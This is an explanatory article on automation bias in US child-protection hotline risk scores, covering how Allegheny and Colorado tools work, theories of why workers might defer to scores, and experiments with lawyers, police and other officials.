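# Automation bias in child protection and the removal of children from their families

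## How a report becomes an investigation, a service or a removal

Child-protection agencies in the United States handle about four million calls a year that allege abuse or neglect. Staff decide which of the reported families to investigate, which to help at home, and when to seek to place a child in foster care. Some agencies have given staff a risk score, usually from 1 to 20, that ranks a reported child by the predicted chance of a later event, most often placement in foster care within two years. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first such tool at its hotline in August 2016. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. In child protection, the worry is that it leads agencies to remove children who could safely have stayed at home.

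Critics make four claims against the scores, and any one of them could be true without the others. The most familiar is that workers rely on the scores too much. In Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), critics complained that Allegheny's tool had an "outsized role in deciding families' fates". In interviews for a 2022 study by Kawakami and colleagues, some of the county's screeners said they felt pressure to follow it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeats that finding in its April 2024 review of the research.

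Another claim is that relying on the score makes removal more likely. Part of the argument is about when the score appears. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago who speaks well of the tool's designers, told the Associated Press that contact with the hotline and an investigator raises a child's chance of removal. A United Nations report of February 2025, quoted in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, criticised American child welfare as a whole because it "prioritizes removal and family separation over the provision of essential social services", a criticism that applies whether or not agencies use scores.

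The claim that workers lose their own judgement appears mostly indirectly, in officials' assurances that staff will still make the decisions. Alex Adams, who heads the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), said in StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* that predictive models should never replace the decisions of skilled staff. His assurance doesn't address how years of reading scores might affect the judgement of the staff who decide.

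The last complaint is about cost. Kath Xu, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked the Associated Press whether a tool that had cost over a million dollars was the best use of Allegheny's resources. In discussion groups that Stapleton and colleagues held in 2022, parents, attorneys and social workers said the money would do more good if it went to families.

### One neglect report, step by step

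Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh calls to report that a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes in detail what happens after such a call. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built Allegheny's tool under contract to the county.) State staff first classify the call. If it alleges abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, the county must investigate, and no score is used in that decision. The teacher's call alleges neglect, as most referrals do, so the county can choose whether to investigate.

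A screener in a central office checks who lives in the household and looks the family up in Allegheny County's linked records. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), reads the result, and recommends either an investigation or closure. A supervisor reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision. Between 2010 and September 2019, the county sent 44 percent of neglect referrals to investigation, excluding families who already had an open case.

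If the referral goes forward, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may gather medical information. State law allows 60 days for the investigation. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case. If they don't, the county's involvement ends. An open case can lead to monitoring by a social worker or to in-home services such as therapy or parenting support, which may be voluntary or mandatory. It can also lead to removal, which a court orders if there are imminent and unresolved concerns for the child's safety. Removal can happen during the investigation or at any time after the case opens.

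| Step in Allegheny County | Who decides | Sees the AFST result? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the call as abuse or neglect | State staff | No |
| Recommending investigation or closure | Screener | Yes |
| Approving the recommendation | Call-screening supervisor | Yes |
| Investigating, and opening a case | Investigator and supervisor | No |
| Working with the family in an open case | Caseworker | No |
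| Ordering removal | Court | No |

Removal is uncommon even after an investigation. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, at least one child entered foster care within three months in 9 percent of the neglect referrals that the county investigated. Their figures also imply that roughly 2 percent of the referrals that screeners closed were followed by a removal within three months, presumably after a new report or other new contact.

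The county withholds the score from nearly everyone involved after the hotline stage. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster care placement specialist there, told the Associated Press that staff working on later stages of a case could see the report and the screening decision but never the tool. A judge once demanded a family's score, and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Parents could not see their scores either, but Douglas County, Colorado, said it would share them on request.

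In Larimer County, Colorado, a team screens most referrals, whereas Allegheny uses a lone screener. Grimon and Mills (2026) describe Larimer's procedure in *Better Together?*, as part of a randomised trial. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and most referrals go to a team of about five that meets the next weekday morning. A team member, usually the supervisor, looks up the score only after someone has read the full allegation aloud, and the group then talks until everyone agrees. These teams send about 30 percent of referrals to an investigator. Families whose referrals they close may get an offer of voluntary help, but many never learn that anyone reported them. Investigators had no access to the tool. They could have found a score in the meeting notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of no case in which an investigator did.

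If only hotline staff see the score, it can raise the number of removals only by changing which families investigators visit, because investigators cannot defer to a score they haven't seen. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's human services department, makes this argument and notes that a contested case goes before a judge, with attorneys on both sides. Chor replies that the hotline is the most consequential place to put a score because nothing later happens without it, which can be true even if Dalton is right.

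### How a model turns records into a score

A predictive risk model is built from old referrals whose outcomes the agency already knows. For the first version of Allegheny's model, developers took nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and about 800 pieces of information in government records at the time of each call. They looked for the combination that best predicted what happened to the child afterwards. That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped this outcome, reasoning that including it could produce high scores for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

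The Colorado model used roughly 500,000 records, each pairing a child with a referral, from the same years. Its form is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of facts about the household into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here p is the predicted chance that the child enters foster care within two years, each x is a fact such as the number of earlier referrals, and each b is the weight given to that fact. The developers estimated the weights from old records with a method called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many to zero, so that only the more useful facts remain. They then sorted the predictions into twenty bands and used the band number as the score.

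Most of the predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection. Neither county uses race as an input, and the Colorado county also leaves out the allegation in the current call. The hungry seven-year-old would get the same score there if the teacher had reported a broken arm. Workers' training included examples where the score didn't match the allegation. A child with no history may score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires to be investigated, and a child with a long history may score high when the caller has described nothing that counts as maltreatment.

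The screen in Colorado also displayed the probability behind each score:

| Score | Predicted chance of foster care within two years | Children out of 100 expected not to enter foster care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5% | More than 99 |
| 15 | 14% | 86 |
| 20 | 48% | 52 |

Even for children with the highest score, the model predicts that slightly more than half will not enter foster care within two years. Risk also rises much faster than the score. A 20 is only a third higher than a 15 but stands for more than three times the risk. Workers knew that the relationship was uneven, but as far as Grimon and Mills could tell from the meeting notes, the workers discussed only the score and never the percentage.

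Given a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care and another who did not, the Colorado model assigns the higher risk to the child who entered care about 76 times in 100. The figure for Allegheny's model was 72 in an internal county report from 2019, and chance alone would give 50. The scores are useful information about groups of children but rather weak information about any one child.

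The model predicts foster care placement, a decision made by agencies and courts, as a stand-in for danger. In the training data, a child removed without good reason therefore counts as having been in danger, and a maltreated child who stayed at home counts as safe. Developers chose placement because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's files. Some outside evidence supports the choice. In the control group of the Colorado trial, where workers saw no scores, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment.

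### What Allegheny's screeners see

The AFST calculates a score for every child in the home, but the screener sees only the highest. In many cases, one of two default rules replaces that score with a notice, so the screener sees no number.

The high-risk protocol applies when the score is above 17 and the household includes at least one child aged 16 or under. The system then defaults the referral to investigation, and closing it requires a supervisor's explicit approval. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a low-risk protocol that applies when the score is below 11 and no child is under 12. The system then recommends closure, but the screener can choose to investigate without anyone's permission. Referrals that fall between these two groups have no default, and the screener weighs the score alongside everything else.

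Disagreeing with a high score takes an extra step that disagreeing with a low score does not, and any pressure from the defaults pushes more toward investigating than away from it. At first, the low-risk rule also covered only about 4 percent of referrals.

The county has changed the thresholds more than once. It had no low-risk rule before 2018. The version that began in November 2018 covered scores below 10 where all the children were over 11, according to a timeline in a note by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which differs slightly from their main description. In October 2019 the county extended the rule to scores of 12 or less with no child aged 6 or younger. By April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the high-risk rule as covering scores of 18 to 20 with a child younger than 16, and noted that supervisors regularly override both defaults. The findings of any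 study of the AFST therefore describe the tool under the rules in force during the years studied.

### Deference and informed use

Automation bias can take two forms. A worker may follow a wrong score, or may overlook a danger because the score did not flag it. The opposite fault, giving a score less weight than it deserves, is called algorithm aversion.

Deference is a narrower term that means following the score when one's own assessment of the case points the other way. Suppose the screener thinks the teacher's call is minor until a score of 17 appears. If the screener rereads the file because of the score, finds three earlier reports of the same kind and changes the decision, that is informed use. If the screener finds nothing new but sends an investigator anyway because 17 is high, that is deference. Deferring may still be the better decision, since the score could be a better guide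 than the screener's own judgment. It is automation bias only when the screener gives the score more weight than it deserves.

These distinctions make the evidence hard to interpret. Agency records contain the score and the decision, but seldom what the screener thought before seeing the score. If decisions match scores more closely after an agency adopts a tool, the cause could be either informed use of the scores or deference to them. Cases in which the score was wrong, or in which someone recorded a judgement before seeing it, are more useful for telling the two apart. Default rules complicate the comparison, because a screener may follow the high-risk protocol to avoid requesting an override, without particularly trusting the score.

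A false positive is an intervention that a family did not need, and a false negative is a failure to intervene where a child needed it. Researchers cannot observe need directly, so they use a substitute. Rittenhouse and colleagues use later removals, which assumes that children enter foster care only when they are victims of maltreatment. They concede that this is not always true, but argue that the AFST is unlikely to have changed how often removal decisions are wrong. Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which avoids treating the agency's own decisions as the truth but misses harm that never brings a child to a hospital.

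### Where the tools are in use

Risk scores remain unusual. In December 2025, ACF gathered 21 state and local agencies to discuss them. According to StateScoop, only four of the states represented had counties that used them: California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania. Oregon's inclusion is odd, since its state agency had earlier halted a screening algorithm. A June 2026 survey by FREOPP, a think tank that favours the tools, covers Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, three Colorado counties, Los Angeles County, and Idaho, which uses a model statewide. Earlier, in 2021, the ACLU counted at least 26 states where agencies had considered algorithmic tools and at least 11 that had deployed them.

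Some newer tools are used beyond the hotline. Los Angeles gives its scores to supervisors of investigations already under way, and Idaho uses its model both at intake and in supervision. Allegheny keeps its investigators from seeing a score, but neither place has that barrier in the same form, so deference to the scores could affect removal more directly.

An executive order of 13 November 2025, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, directs the federal health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics. It names recruiting foster carers, matching children with them and targeting funds as uses, but not hotline screening. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, published by the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) in March 2026, does recommend predictive models for hotline screening, as well as for overseeing investigations and monitoring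 children who remain at home. An internal ACF report, described in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), cautions that the tools are no substitute for a strong workforce.

In August 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) awarded $6 million to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation for three-year pilots due to begin on 30 September. Any state can also claim federal funds for half of certain costs. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) gives two aims, to divert low-risk families from the system and to ensure that children who "truly need placement receive it quickly". ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires agencies to evaluate their risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". Adams describes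 all the pilots as "decision support, not decision making". Nebraska's pilot will inform decisions about placement and about returning children to their parents, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*.

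## Why a score might push workers toward removal, and why it might not

The idea that people follow machines against better evidence comes largely from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly computerised aircraft. They used "automation bias" to describe the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching for information themselves. These include omission errors, where people miss something the machine did not flag, and commission errors, where they act on its wrong instruction.

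A screener makes an omission error by closing a referral about a child in danger because the score is low, and a commission error by sending an investigator to a safe family because the score is high. Automation bias as psychologists first described it can cause either error, and only commission errors push toward removal, so the bias has no built-in direction.

### Failing to look

In the first of five experiments for NASA that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 undergraduates operated a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the gauges or map on the screen contradicted. The experimenters had told the students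 that these instruments were always right and that the aid was not, but the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100 overall, compared with 84 for those without it, which shows that a tool can cause new kinds of error and still reduce the total.

Skitka wanted to know whether people saw the gauges and discounted them, or never looked. Three later experiments used written scenarios that showed students both sources side by side and stated how reliable each was. In the aircraft scenario the bias disappeared, and students generally followed the more reliable source, computer or gauge. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to check. If that is also true of child protection, a screener who sees a score of 19 first and then skims the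 file is more likely to make such an error than a team in Larimer County that hears the whole allegation before anyone looks up the score.

Adding a second person may not help much. In another of the experiments, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, and so did students who saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Training about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

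The written scenarios also showed a bias unrelated to computers. In one, a student supervised a nuclear reactor. One source indicated overheating, which called for a shutdown, and the other showed nothing wrong. Students tended to shut the reactor down regardless of which source indicated the fault, and the tendency was stronger when a real fault could have released radioactivity. Skitka calls this an action bias. A neglect referral has some of the same features, since a child could die if the worker does nothing. If workers act whenever any information looks alarming, a score gives them one more possible reason to act, and interventions would rise even if nobody trusted the computer more than the caller.

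It is uncertain how far this applies to caseworkers. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and screeners have no equivalent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks from their own field. Some studies of experts doing realistic work did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker than that from studies of paid online participants with no stake in the answer.

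Researchers also disagree about which tasks produce automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that most work on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while people tend to distrust algorithms that forecast human behaviour. But most of the studies in which the 2025 survey found automation bias involved forecasts. Hotline screening combines elements of diagnosis and forecasting, since screeners must judge whether a child is in danger now and whether harm is likely later.

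### Unequal blame

A worker who wrongly leaves a child at home may face an inquiry and press coverage if the child dies, while a needless removal may never come to light, because nobody can observe how the child would have fared at home. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, make the same point about judges, who may face no scrutiny for jailing a harmless defendant because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released.

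People can often blame an earlier decision not to investigate, too. Using California investigations from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children whom the state confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Munro (2018) argues in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection* that when organisations punish error, workers hide their mistakes and deal defensively with families. A state peer review of child welfare in Hillsborough County, Florida, described staff as "unnecessarily risk adverse" because they feared child deaths and the media. The quotation comes from a Youth Today opinion article, *Tampa child welfare puts too many kids in foster care* (2018), which blames two newspapers for starting the panic. The reviewers' description of the staff is better evidence than the article's claim about the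 newspapers.

If workers fear a death more than a needless removal, they will practice defensively and remove children too readily, with or without a predictive risk model. The score makes this worse only if it changes how they are blamed. It might, because it leaves a record. After a death, a reviewer who finds a score of 19 in the file can ask why the screener closed the referral, and "the call sounded minor" is a weaker answer than it would have been without the score.

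But a recorded score can also protect workers. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees, and a screener who closes a referral with a score of 3 can similarly point to the score to defend the decision. If so, a low score could make workers less defensive than they were before the tool was introduced.

### A worked example

Suppose a worker has to decide whether to intervene. Let p be the worker's estimate of the chance of serious harm if nobody intervenes, L the loss from wrongly leaving the child, and W the loss from wrongly intervening. The worker intervenes when

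p × L > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as p > W / (L + W). If L = 9 and W = 1, the threshold is 1/10, so the worker intervenes when the chance of serious harm is above 10 percent. All the values in this example are illustrative. L and W are losses as the worker feels them, so they include blame as well as concern for the child.

Informed use of a score changes the screener's estimate of the risk. For example, a screener who put the risk at 8 percent might reread the file after seeing a high score and raise the estimate to 12 percent.

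The score can also change the threshold while p stays where it was. Suppose contradicting the score costs the worker 0.5, perhaps in paperwork or an awkward conversation with a supervisor. When the score is high, leaving the child carries the extra cost, so the worker intervenes if

9p + 0.5 > 1 − p, or p > 5 percent.

When the score is low, intervening carries the extra cost, and the condition becomes

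9p > (1 − p) + 0.5, or p > 15 percent.

A family that the worker puts at 8 percent now gets an intervention if its score is high, although the worker has learned nothing new about it. A family at 12 percent, which would have got an intervention before, is now left alone if its score is low. Fear of contradicting the score, which some Allegheny screeners have described in interviews, therefore makes decisions follow the score more closely in both directions. The effect on the total number of interventions depends on how many families are in each group. If the worker already puts most high-scoring families well above 10 percent, the fear changes very little for them.

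Small burdens of this sort do seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

### The score as a reference point

In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, disagreeing with a recommendation carries an extra penalty for the decision-maker only when the disagreement turns out to be a mistake. They treat a flat penalty for any disagreement as a side case. They derive the main model's penalty from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, which holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses from that point more strongly than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommended action sets the reference point.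 A mistake therefore feels worse to someone who departed from the recommendation than to someone who followed it, because only the person who departed from it has done worse than the reference point.

Suppose a loss feels twice as bad when the worker has gone against the score. If a child with a high score is left at home and harmed, the loss is now 18 instead of 9, and the threshold for intervening falls to 1/19, or about 5 percent. If the worker intervenes needlessly despite a low score, the loss is 2 instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent. The added loss is nine times larger for the child wrongly left at home, but the thresholds still move in both directions because each depends on the ratio of the two losses.

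Loss aversion alone, then, does not produce a general shift toward removal. The most direct cause of such a shift would be workers facing worse consequences, relative to the ordinary stakes, for contradicting a high score than for contradicting a low one. McLaughlin and Spiess think institutions often create that imbalance. For example, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. In child protection, the imbalance could arise because a reviewer may find a high score in the file of a child who died, or because Allegheny's high-risk protocol requires extra approval to close a referral.

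| Illustrative assumption, with L = 9 and W = 1 | Threshold when the score is high | Threshold when the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the score costs nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Any contradiction costs 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| Only contradicting a high score costs 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| Mistakes feel twice as bad if they contradict the score | 5% | 18% |
| Only wrongly leaving a high-scoring child feels twice as bad | 5% | 10% |
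| A low score protects the worker from blame, cutting L to 4 | 10% | 20% |

The two versions of the model differ when a worker is certain that a child is safe. If the extra penalty applies only to mistakes, the worker can ignore a high score, because there is no mistake to fear. If the penalty is flat, applying whenever a worker contradicts a high score, a large enough penalty would lead the worker to intervene anyway. In the example, it would have to be greater than 1. Investigations that workers privately think pointless would therefore suggest a flat penalty, such as pressure from management, more than fear of being wrong.

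McLaughlin and Spiess also show that a recommendation adds information but can lead people to ignore what only they know, and that in some settings the harm outweighs the benefit. The risk is greatest in uncertain cases and for decision-makers who have less experience or know less about the case. A score alone can have this effect, because a worker may read a high number as an instruction. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the middle of the range, where they are least useful for deciding what to do and the worker's own information matters most.

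The arguments so far consider one decision at a time, but agencies cannot investigate everyone. If staffing is fixed and high-scoring families get more investigations, other families must get fewer. Removals could still rise, even without any deference to the score, because investigators would visit more of the children with the greatest predicted chance of placement. A rise in removals after an agency adopts a tool is therefore consistent with automation bias but is poor evidence for it by itself.

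### When removals seem to confirm the model

Agencies help decide which children enter foster care, so once workers use a score, it can influence the outcome analysts later check it against.

Take 1,000 families with high scores and 1,000 with low scores, and suppose that the children in both groups are in equal danger, so that the model is useless. Suppose workers investigate 80 percent of the high-scoring families and 30 percent of the low-scoring ones. Removal follows in 9 percent of investigated cases and 2 percent of the others, roughly the rates in Allegheny's neglect referrals. The high-scoring group then has 76 removals and the low-scoring group 41. An analyst who compared scores with placements would conclude that the model works, when the whole difference came from where investigators went. (In practice, part of the gap between 9 and 2 percent exists because screeners pick out the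 more serious referrals, so the example overstates the effect.)

If developers then retrain the model on those records, it will give more weight to whatever produced the high scores. Families with a long agency history, for instance, would be investigated more often, which would add to their history. Needless removals would not correct the model, since each one enters the data as a successful prediction.

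Part of this problem did not apply to Allegheny's first model, because its training data came from before the county had a score. The data therefore reflected the agency's habits but not the tool's influence. Keeping scores from investigators also prevents the scores from influencing them directly, but scores can still affect removals by leading to extra investigations.

Feedback can also make a good model look bad. If a high score leads to an investigation, and the investigator arranges drug treatment that keeps the family together, the record shows a high-scoring child who never entered foster care. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which help avoid both errors.

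### Theories that predict less deference

Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, is the tendency most directly opposed to automation bias. In a later version of their 2020 paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova review experiments in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Letting people adjust the output reduced the aversion. Child protection workers also have specific reasons to distrust a score. Colorado's model, for example, does not include the current allegation.

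An experiment outside child protection suggests how strong the tendency can be. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice from an AI system about 45 percent of the time. One group switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice 9 percent of the time, and the other did so 4 percent of the time. These percentages share a denominator, so the gap between rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice partly reflects how often the advice was right.

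Workers might also follow the score only when it fits what they already believe about a person or group, which public administration researchers call selective adherence. Studies of bail decisions show this pattern. Albright, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, found that judges overrode predictions of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson and Doleac, cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, found that judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants, possibly because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. In child protection, a worker who expects trouble from poor families might accept their high scores and override their low ones. Removals would then rise for those families even if the county's total barely changed.

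A more optimistic view is that workers treat the score as one fact among several. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a screener also has to consider the content of the call, recent investigations and the resources available. A worker may therefore trust the score as a measure of risk and still decide against it. Grimon and Mills also distinguish between how much danger a child is in and how much an investigation would help. Another visit might achieve little for a family with a score of 18, ten old reports and nothing new, but help a great deal in a family with a score of 9 and a violent new partner in the home. A worker who thinks this way would use the score as a prompt to ask what has changed, and would often not follow it.

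Several of these theories are consistent with more removals among high-scoring children, including the theory that workers use the score well. The theories differ more in what they predict workers will do when the score is wrong.

| Theory | When the score is wrong | Pattern of decisions | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias from failing to check | Workers follow it, whether it is too high or too low | Closer to the score throughout | More among safe children with high scores, fewer among endangered children with low scores |
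| Fear of contradiction, equal in both directions | Workers follow it when unsure | Closer to the score, mostly in uncertain cases | No predictable change in the total |
| Fear of contradiction, with more blame for ignoring high scores | Workers follow scores that are too high more than scores that are too low | More intervention at high scores, little change at low ones | More overall, unless staffing limits investigations |
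| Algorithm aversion | Workers override it, but override correct scores too | Little change after the tool arrives | Little change |
| Selective adherence | Workers follow errors that match their beliefs about the family | Different treatment of families with the same score | More for families that workers already suspect |
| The score as one more fact | Workers catch many errors by using other information | Changes that depend on the allegation and on what help is possible | Up or down, but closer to actual harm |

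## Experiments with written cases

Agency records usually don't show what a decision-maker thought before seeing a risk score. Researchers can record this in an experiment with written cases by asking for an opinion, showing a randomly chosen score, and then asking again. Trail (2024) did this in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* with about 250 American lawyers, judges and law students who had experience of child welfare or juvenile law.

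### Two children, judged twice

Trail, a former foster care attorney, registered the design in advance and recruited people through law firms, state agencies, closed Facebook groups and two professional events. Nearly 43 percent of participants had practised for 18 years or more, but only ten were judges and 19 were attorneys for child-protection agencies.

Participants acted as the judge in two cases that came from real Texas disputes over removal. One involved neglect and possibly medical neglect of Jonas, a 10-year-old, and the other involved Carlos, a 5-year-old who may have been neglected. Participants rated how likely they were to take the child into state custody, to place him in a foster home, and to leave him with his mother, on a six-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". They also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

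They then saw a risk score, labelled low, medium or high, and a statement that the algorithm was 90 percent accurate. The same questions followed, each now beginning "Given the new predictive risk modeling score".

The table compares the groups' second answers, adjusting for each person's first answer and background. The units appear to be points on the six-point scale.

| Decision | Medium score compared with low | High score compared with low |
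|---|---|---|
| Take Jonas into state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 |
| Place Jonas in a foster home | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.72 |
| Leave Jonas with his mother | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Take Carlos into state custody | +0.37 | +0.79 |
| Place Carlos in a foster home | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Leave Carlos with his mother | −0.31 | −0.78 |

On every question, the gap between a high score and a low one was less than one step on the scale. The first answer was still the best predictor of the second. These averages could come from many people changing their answers slightly or from a few reversing their decision, and only a reversal would change what happened to the child.

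Average confidence hardly changed. The largest change was a rise from 3.54 to 3.63 on whether to take Jonas into custody. These averages combine all three score levels, so people who felt surer because the score matched their judgment could have offset people who felt less sure because it didn't. But when Trail compared the score levels, they made no significant difference to confidence in Jonas's case, and only the medium score made one in Carlos's.

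Participants' values also mattered a little. A questionnaire scored them from −40 to 40 on whether they put keeping families together or child safety first. Among people who gave the same first answer about taking Jonas into custody, those who scored 40 points further toward child safety gave second answers about 0.4 points higher on average. For Carlos, the link between values and answers about custody was not significant.

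### Which way the scores pushed

Trail argues that even a medium score, shown as 10, pushed people toward removal, perhaps because putting a number on a moderate risk makes it more worrying. The published comparison can't establish this, because everyone saw a score before answering again.

On the question of Jonas's custody, the medium group's answers were about 0.3 points higher than the low group's, and the high group's were about 0.6 points higher. One explanation is that the low score had no effect, while the medium and high scores raised answers by 0.3 and 0.6. But the gaps would be the same if the medium score had no effect, the low score reduced answers by 0.3 and the high score raised them by 0.3. Introducing scores makes removal more likely overall if the first explanation is right, but might not change the overall likelihood if the second is right, because scores would then push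 answers in both directions.

The same problem affects the finding that low scores made people less willing to remove a child. On Carlos's custody, Trail reports an effect of +0.79 for a high score compared with a low one, and −0.79 for a low score compared with a high one, which is the same result with the sign reversed. People who saw low scores ended up more in favour of leaving the child at home than people who saw high scores, but the tables don't show how far either group moved from its first answers. The first answers could settle this, and Trail has made the data available.

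Medium scores may also have little influence in practice. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers in recorded meetings disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

### Influence and automation bias

Trail assigned the scores at random, so they contained no information about Jonas or Carlos. Participants could not have known this, and someone who believed the tool was 90 percent accurate had good reason to pay attention to it.

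Suppose "90 percent accurate" means that the tool flags 90 percent of children in danger and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. A lawyer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Jonas is in danger then sees a high score. The new estimate should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79 percent.

If the tool were right only 70 percent of the time in each group, the same calculation would give 50 percent. A lawyer who believed the stated accuracy should therefore have become much more worried, and a shift of less than one step might have been too small. The experiment shows that scores influence legal decisions, but it has no standard for how much influence would have been too much. The results could reflect automation bias, sensible use of the information as described, or some algorithm aversion.

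Trail acknowledges that no tool discussed in the paper reaches 90 percent accuracy, and puts Allegheny's at 70 to 80 percent. Even that range measures how well the model ranks children, not how often a high score is right. A lawyer who knew how many high-scoring children stay out of foster care might have changed their answer much less.

A real score may also add less to what a worker already knows. The Colorado tool that Grimon and Mills tested drew on child welfare records that workers could already read, and 70 percent of the reported families had such records. A worker there can look up the records behind a high score and may find only old reports the team has already discussed. The lawyers had no file to open, so the experiment couldn't test whether people fail to check, which is the main cause of commission errors according to Skitka.

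The wording of the second round may also have inflated the differences in the table. Participants who read "given the new predictive risk modeling score" may have felt that repeating their first answer would mean ignoring the question. All three groups saw this wording, but any wish to cooperate would raise answers in the high-score group and lower them in the low-score group, even if nobody found the score persuasive.

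### Experiments with other officials

Few experiments on AI advice test people who do the job in question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or paid online workers, and about a third simulated the AI system. Trail's participants did know the field, but the algorithm was hypothetical.

An experiment with police officers in the Netherlands had rather different results. For *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen recruited 124 officers in 2021 for an online experiment about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing offenders, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place police would normally prefer. The system recommended that place in some cases and the other place in the rest,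 with or without an explanation.

Across 294 completed cases, officers trusted the advice more when it matched ordinary police judgement. Average trust on a seven-point scale was about 5.3 for matching advice, 4.7 for contrary advice without an explanation, and 5.0 for contrary advice with one. The effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Officers who trusted the advice more were also somewhat more likely to follow it.

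Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, trusting advice that fits what they already think, and that automation bias is less of a risk in front-line work than in other automated fields. The difference in trust supports the first conclusion. But the officers still rated contrary advice above the middle of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that they trust only advice that confirms their views. The analysis also excluded a group that had received no recommendation, so the results don't show how many officers the system sent somewhere they would not otherwise have gone.

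In an earlier set of experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants assessed a teacher after reading a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher's work. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. A second study repeated this result but also found selective adherence, meaning that people followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. A later study of civil servants found neither effect.

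Trail's experiment has no such comparison. The lawyers might have changed their judgments just as much if an experienced social worker had called Jonas "high risk". If so, the results would reflect the influence of expert advice in general, and replacing the score with a human assessment would not make the decisions more independent.

A 2020 article in *Law and Human Behavior*, summarised in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, found that risk information led criminal judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. If child-protection workers behaved similarly, high scores would affect poor families most. An experiment could test this by varying the income given for Jonas's mother.

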